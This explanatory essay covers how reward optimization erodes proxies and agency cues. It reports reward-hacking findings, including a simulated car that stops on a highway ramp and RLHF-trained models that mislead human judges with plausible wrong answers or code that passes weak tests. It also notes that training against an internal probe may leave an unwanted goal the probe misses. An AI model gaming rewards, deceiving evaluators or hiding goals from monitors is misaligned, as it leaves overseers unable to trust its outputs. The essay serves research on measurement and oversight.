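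They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the model they started from. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score, relative to its starting value, followed these curves:

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is not the optimization pressure in the earlier formulas. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

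Differentiating the best-of-N curve gives the marginal gain, which is how much the gold score rises for a small increase in d:

marginal gain = α − 2βd

This shrinks from the start, but the gold score keeps rising until d = α/(2β). The table shows the curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Candidates, N | d | Gold score | Gold score if β were 0 | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
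| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.16 | −0.26 |

With ten candidates, the marginal gain has already fallen by nearly half. A developer who looked only at the gold score would see it improve up to about 1,400 candidates and decline only slightly by 60,000. Validity can therefore degrade continuously long before the harm is visible.

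The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so the marginal gain is approximately how much true reward comes with each extra unit of proxy score. This makes it more like a slope than a correlation. The slope relates averages at successive levels of pressure, and the relation across responses at any one level could differ.

The curve for reinforcement learning is less informative about light pressure. Its marginal gain is α − β − β·log d, which drops by about 0.69β each time d doubles. But the formula makes the marginal gain infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than the other method to reach the same results, so the same d does not represent the same pressure in both. Whether a loss looks even therefore depends partly on the scale chosen for pressure.

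### Matching the curves to the mechanisms

Gao and colleagues map their own results onto the four kinds of Goodhart's law. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. They expect causal Goodhart to behave like the regressional kind. For example, if longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length gives longer answers that are no better. Their experiment does not cover adversarial Goodhart.

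The mapping is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment did not separate the mechanisms. Noise and causal failure can both take a constant share of each gain in proxy score, so a curve of average reward isn't enough to distinguish them. The difference matters to an observer of agency cues, because causal failure changes her regression line and noise doesn't. Attributing the β term to range failure is also odd, because range failure shouldn't affect ordinary values, yet the β term reduces the marginal gain from the start. One explanation is that even light selection occasionally picks an unfamiliar response, and does so more often as pressure rises, as in the example about planning.

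If the β term reflects range failure, new comparisons should help, because they train the reward model on the responses that the language model now produces. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting comparisons in k rounds during reinforcement learning would add β·d·log k to the final gold score and leave the α term unchanged. They assume that both constants stay the same from round to round, but they did not test this.

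### Later scaling laws

Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, produces a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three such methods, including direct preference optimization, and had GPT-4 judge whether each model's summary was better than a human one. As d increased, the models' win rate typically rose and then fell, although the largest model's hardly declined under one of the methods.

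When the penalty on divergence was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the training data. Harm that starts this early is hard to describe as a problem of extreme optimization. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so these results don't settle the exact shape of the decline.

The point where further pressure stops helping also depends on how much feedback the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

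gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit rises only with more comparisons, and very slowly.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the square root of log M by 40%, so a developer could collect 500 times as much feedback without being able to apply much more optimization pressure safely.

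In this theory, under ideal conditions, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to d until the comparisons run out, and then stops. This resembles a late failure more than the steady loss in Gao and colleagues' curve. But these conditions include a well-chosen set of comparisons and a proxy that makes the best possible use of them, and real reward models may fall short of this at every level of pressure. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and leave human preferences and actual training to future work.

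### Sudden drops

The decline can also be sudden rather than smooth. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game. As the agents became more capable, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the researchers rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller models merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp and never merged, which raised both the average speed and the average commute time. Speed was a good cue to short commutes until a model was capable enough to raise speed without shortening commutes. A chatbot's stated wants could similarly remain valid cues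 through many small improvements and then fail when it learns a new way to please raters. However, the sudden drops occurred between models of different sizes, so they don't show that training one model further would cause a similar drop.

Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed reward and the true reward were strongly positively correlated in most cases, including some where true reward fell. True reward can therefore fall even when the two are highly correlated.

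*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) comes closer to the idea of ecological validity, because it defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that a base policy produces. The paper compares this correlation before and after optimization in traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and in feedback training of a language model. The correlation was positive in each case under the base policy, but broke down under unrestrained optimization of the proxy.

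Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking occurs only if true reward ends up below that of the base policy. Optimization can go very far before it crosses that threshold. In the numerical example above, the gold score doesn't return to zero until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates. The threshold suits a developer who wants to know whether optimization has made things worse overall, but an observer who relies on the proxy as a cue would want a much earlier one.

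### Human judges before and after training

These experiments all track reward, which doesn't show what happens to people's judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured those judgments directly. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. They saw outputs from before and after feedback training without knowing which was which, and judged whether each output was correct, not whether the system had goals.

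| Task and training signal | Judges' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so judges with an error rate of 58.5% would have done better by guessing. Their approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three settings, although correctness barely changed. The programming judges spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

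These figures may overstate what ordinary feedback training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions they checked couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right even though it can hardly learn to answer correctly.

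In their post on ICLR Blogposts, they report fixing these problems, switching to a newer language model and repeating the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the other question-answering setting or the programming experiment, so the effect on judges could still be real in some form. The criticism is strong enough that the effect sizes in the table shouldn't be applied to current systems.

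Even accurate figures of this kind could not show whether judgment deteriorates evenly, because Wen and colleagues compared only the start and the end of training. A steady decline and a late collapse would both fit those two points.

### Which cues fail first?

The programming experiment gives some indication of which cues lose validity. In a pilot study, the judges had mostly relied on writing two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Judges' verdicts correlated 0.59 with this reward and 0.49 with correctness. After training, the model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the judges wrote, while wrong programs from before training usually failed the first one. In one example, the program from after training passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

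Passing a simple test had become a poor cue, but the full set of tests still exposed the faults. The loss of validity fell on the cue that judges weighed most. The table of predictions assigns this pattern to an adversary, but ordinary training was enough to produce it because the reward copied the judges' habits. Where raters and observers rely on the same agency cues, a concentrated loss of validity would not be enough to show that anyone had set out to exploit observers.

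A cue's simplicity may matter too. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of a trained model's shift in preferences was explained by response length. Length explained more in smaller models and when the permitted divergence was small. They suggest that models with limited capacity, or little room to change, rely more on simple features. If this also holds for agency cues, light training would affect a stock phrase such as "I'd love to help" before it affected persistence through a long task. Correcting for length did not stop performance from declining under heavier pressure, so protecting one cue may leave others exposed.

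Evidence on self-descriptions shows no clear differences in validity between one kind and another. When Han and colleagues compared trained models' personality ratings with their behaviour, the share of associations that ran in the same direction as in humans varied from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Every confidence interval included 50%, the figure expected by chance.

Training can also make cues look more trustworthy. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tested 18 models and found stronger evidence that personality tests were reliable and valid in larger models and those trained to follow instructions. In questionnaires given by Han and colleagues, only two of the five main personality traits were significantly related to self-regulation in base models, while all five were in the trained versions. A model that describes itself as calm, organized and self-controlled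 presents a consistent picture, as a person would. But training could make a system's statements more consistent with one another without making them more valid as cues to its behaviour.

### The missing measurement

Researchers could test how the validity of agency cues falls by repeating the earlier design, which checks stated wants against what systems do after an interruption, for several cues and at several checkpoints during feedback training. To measure persistence, they would have to count retries in different tasks from the ones they interrupt. Otherwise, persistence would be part of the criterion used to test it.

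For each cue and checkpoint, researchers would need the correlation, the regression line, and the average error at low, ordinary and high values of the cue. If the correlation fell but the regression line stayed the same, that would suggest noise. Errors confined to unusually high or low values would suggest range failure, whereas a line that changed at ordinary values by the first checkpoint would point to a causal effect. They would also need observers to judge the systems, to tell whether the cues observers weight most heavily had lost the most validity.

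Nobody seems to have published a study that measures the validity of agency cues across many levels of optimization pressure. The experiments on reward covered many levels of pressure but no agency cues. Wen and colleagues used human judges, but they tested only two points in training and used a different criterion. The OLMo 2 study covered several stages of training but only counted claims of an inner life.

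The main obstacle would probably be the number of systems needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in validity from 0.6 to 0.3 at the 5% significance level, researchers testing separate groups of systems at two checkpoints would need about 110 systems in each group. To detect a fall from 0.6 to 0.5, they would need about 760. Following the same systems through training might reduce these numbers, but small early losses would still be much harder to detect than a late collapse. Researchers running a small study could therefore find no significant change until the final checkpoints and conclude that validity fails only under extreme optimization, even if it had been falling all along.

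## Can observers find cues that remain valid?

An observer who can no longer trust what an agent says it wants may still be able to judge its goals from other cues. Brunswik called this vicarious functioning. Cues to the same fact overlap, so one can replace another. For example, someone can recognize a friend by her walk when it is too dark to see her face.

Suppose stated wants and persistence each correlate 0.6 with goal-directedness and 0.5 with each other. An observer who weights them equally and with perfect consistency has an achievement of 0.69. Training then turns stated wants into pure noise. Her achievement falls only to 0.60 if she knows this and relies on persistence alone, but it falls to 0.42 if she doesn't know and keeps her old weights.

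A second cue protects an observer much less if training has also changed how often that cue appears, which is most likely when both cues occur in the same responses. If responses that state wants also tend to contain self-reflection, raters who prefer one will make both more common. The two cues will then keep appearing together, and the observer may feel confident even though neither is much evidence of agency. A better substitute is a cue that correlates with stated wants across systems, but not across one system's answers to the same prompt.

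Overlapping cues don't seem to improve judgment by themselves. In Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, achievement averaged 0.61 in tasks with unrelated cues and 0.54 in tasks with highly redundant cues. The tasks with redundant cues also tended to have more cues, and redundancy had no significant effect on achievement once the analysis controlled for the number of cues. These comparisons are between tasks, so they don't show what happens when a judge loses a cue she relied on.

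### Learning which cues to trust

An observer has to learn that a cue has failed before they can drop it. Karelaia and Hogarth compared several kinds of feedback in studies that let people practise. Outcome feedback gives people the right answer after each case. Cognitive feedback describes how they have been weighting the cues, and task information describes how the cues relate to the criterion.

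Practice over about 100 trials raised achievement by an average of 0.18. Task information increased the gain in the part of achievement that depends on the judges, which is the product of matching and consistency. Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback had no detectable benefit. This may be because even the best rule often gives a wrong answer when cues are uncertain, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether the rule is good.

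Practice helped most when cues overlapped. With highly redundant cues, the product of matching and consistency averaged 0.46 in tasks without practice and 0.83 in tasks with it. Practice made no difference when cues were unrelated. People may therefore have to learn to substitute one cue for another in each new environment.

For an observer of chatbots, task information might be a finding that stated wants barely predict whether current systems resume an interrupted task. Nobody seems to have measured this yet. Outcome feedback is also scarce. The observer may learn whether the chatbot finished the task, but that doesn't show what it was trying to do, and what it says about its aim is just another agency cue.

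Whatever she learns may also go out of date with the next model. Detectors of AI-written text have this problem. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that they were highly accurate on the dataset they were trained on, but much less accurate on other kinds of text and on text from other models.

### What experienced users can do

People can learn to recognize AI-written text if they get feedback. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Half of the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right. Their accuracy improved, and their confidence matched it more closely. Participants without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

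Feedback had made no difference in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason for the different results is that the Czech participants could compare two texts on a similar topic side by side, which makes differences easier to spot.

Experience can help observers even when a study gives them no feedback. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people judged whether articles were written by journalists or by language models. Five people who often wrote with language models caught 93% of the GPT-4o articles and wrongly flagged only 3 to 4% of the human ones. Four people with little experience of this kind caught 57% and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, though they were nearly as confident as the experienced judges. The inexperienced judges treated any unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew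 which particular words the models overused.

The same study gives an example of substitution. Russell and colleagues paid the experienced judges for lists of the clues they used, then instructed o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, to avoid those clues. One judge, who had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, had caught 93% of paraphrased GPT-4o articles but caught none of the o1-pro articles. The majority vote of the five judges was still right about all 60 articles in that round, because the others relied on different clues, such as how natural the quotations sounded. But five judges is a small sample, and the researchers recruited four of them after noticing how well the first had done. They also changed the articles only through a prompt, and training against the judges' verdicts might have removed more of the clues.

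Knowing the subject of a text seems to help much less than knowing how language models write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. It also reports that coaches and surgical peer reviewers had trouble distinguishing the two in their own fields.

Authorship is an easier criterion than agency, mainly because people can find out who wrote a text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that AI wrote it, so daily use gives her thousands of examples correctly labelled for authorship, but none labelled for the system's goals. In Kang and colleagues' study, frequent users were more likely to think that Claude 3 Opus was conscious, but without a known answer, the study could not show whether experience had made them better or worse judges. A system's habit of overusing certain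 words also identifies it as the author, whatever goal it was pursuing when it wrote the text.

### Language models as observers

Researchers already use language models to label cues in large collections of text, and might also ask them to judge whether a system has goals. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives reasons for caution. It splits the judge's side of the lens model into two lenses. In the first, a model encodes the cues in its internal activations, and in the second, it turns those activations into an answer. A judgment can therefore fail at the second lens even when the model has encoded everything it needs.

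Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. Post-training is all training after the base stage, including training on instruction examples and feedback. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock measured their sensitivity as d′, roughly how many standard deviations separate the two kinds of text on the model's scale. A d′ of zero is chance performance, and a negative value means that the model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

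Probes on the models' activations separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for summaries. The models' own answers often had a d′ near or below zero. When post-trained models judged the chats with a plain prompt, their d′ ranged from −0.81 to 0.28, whereas people in a separate experiment reached the equivalent of about 1.3. The valid cues were mostly ordinary features of wording, which simple word counts detected as well as the probes did.

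Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, though not for every model and kind of text. Where Laubrock could track the separate stages, most of the drop occurred during training on instruction examples, before any training on preferences, so feedback training was not its main cause. Most of the post-trained models rated chats with long words and many nouns as more AI-like, although the AI-written chats were less formal in this sense. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing.

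On another task, post-training brought the models' answers into line with their internal information. The task was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the answers of one base model, Apertus, had a d′ of −0.88, which is worse than chance. After training on instruction examples, its d′ rose to 4.54, the highest value the test could register. The instruction data for two of the models contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but a search found no requests to judge who wrote a text.

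Laubrock tested whether such examples matter by training a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news article.

| d′ of the answers | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
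| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels made the answers more accurate for three kinds of text but less accurate than chance for chats, because some features that are signs of AI writing in news are signs of human writing in chats.

A developer who wants a model to judge goals would need similar labels, and nobody has them. Labels from one setting, such as whether systems resume interrupted programming tasks, might also mislead the model about conversations. Without labels, the model's judgments may reflect what it was trained to write about AI. For example, a model trained to deny having wants might deny that other systems have them. This is speculation, and Laubrock's results come from fairly small models judging authorship and truth. But those results show that a language model is not a neutral observer and that its answer may not reflect the evidence it has encoded.

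### Discounting cues that training has changed

One proposal is that observers should discount any cue they know training has affected. This guards against the most obvious mistake, reading a chatbot's "I want to" as if a person had written it.

Ignoring a trained cue can be worse than trusting it, because the cue may still be informative. In the earlier examples, half of all systems were goal-directed, and a system that stated a want originally had an 80% chance of being goal-directed. If training alone makes systems state a want half the time, that chance drops to 60%. An observer who ignores the cue and falls back on 50% is then off by 10 points, while one who still expects 80% is off by 20. But where training penalized stated wants, the chance rose to 91%, so an observer who ignores the cue is off by 41 points and one who trusts it is off by only 11.

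An observer can respond by adjusting the discount to the direction of training. Developers could help by publishing how often a model states wants before and after feedback training. These counts would show whether stated wants had become more common or rarer, but not how valid the cue now is. Discounting also doesn't protect the cues an observer turns to next. If raters or companies start to favour those cues, she will have to discount them too, and may run out of cues to use.

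A model can also identify which source is less reliable and still rely on it just as much. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 language models conflicting reports from two sources, then swapped which source had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no effect on which report it chose. GPT-6 Sol's choices followed the swap completely. Adding an explicit principle for weighting the evidence made two other models much more responsive to the sources' records, but had no comparable effect on a smaller one. Researchers who tell a model to discount stated wants should therefore check that its verdicts change.

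### Preferring behaviour that is hard to fake

Observers could instead rely on behaviour that is hard to produce without agency, such as adjusting to new obstacles. Suppose a system with a fixed routine for retrying gets past 70% of obstacles, and a goal-directed system gets past 95%. The goal-directed system is only 1.4 times as likely to get past one obstacle, but it is 21 times as likely to get past ten in a row if the obstacles are different enough for the outcomes to be independent.

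Behaviour can be as easy to imitate as a self-report. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) had nine language models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also cause pain. Some models, including GPT-4o, mostly chose 3 until the stated pain passed a certain level, and then mostly switched. The study was about sentience and did not offer the game as a decisive test of it. The choices are also hard to use as evidence of goals, because each takes only a single digit. A model trained on text about people avoiding severe pain could produce the same pattern as easily as it could write "I don't want to be hurt".

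The more serious objection is that even a cue that is hard to fake loses validity once developers select for it. If they train systems on the same ten obstacles that the test uses, the system with the fixed routine may learn a separate response to each and pass as often as the goal-directed one.

Evaluators can respond by continuing to change the obstacles. As with long tasks, the easiest way for a system to pass reliably may then be to become goal-directed. This argument holds only while the obstacles are really new. Passing also doesn't show which goal the system has, since a system that seeks approval could pass.

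### Looking inside the system

Birch responds to the gaming problem by looking for markers inside a system instead of in what it writes. Raters never see a model's activations, so feedback training can't reward an internal marker merely because raters find it appealing.

The marker is hard to define. According to the pain study, a strict reading of theories of consciousness excludes every language model, while a loose reading includes very simple systems. Goals raise a similar problem, because a thermostat also represents a target in some sense. Researchers can address this by specifying what the marker has to predict, such as which way an agent will turn when they block its path.

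But an internal marker is still a cue, and its validity depends on the population. Laubrock trained probes to recognize AI-written newspaper segments, and in several models the same probes ranked the chats in reverse order. Probes trained before post-training mostly still worked afterwards on activations at the text itself, but lost much of their accuracy on activations where the model forms its answer. Laubrock also warns that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Observers can test for use by changing the internal state and seeing whether behaviour changes with it, but this takes far more access than most observers have.

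Developers can select on internal markers too. If they penalize a model whenever a probe detects an unwanted goal, training may remove the goal or leave it in a form that the probe misses. They can reduce this risk by keeping the probe out of training and using it only to check finished versions. If they discard the versions that fail and release one that passes, they are still selecting on the probe, but this is the milder, regressional kind of selection because it doesn't train any version to evade the probe.
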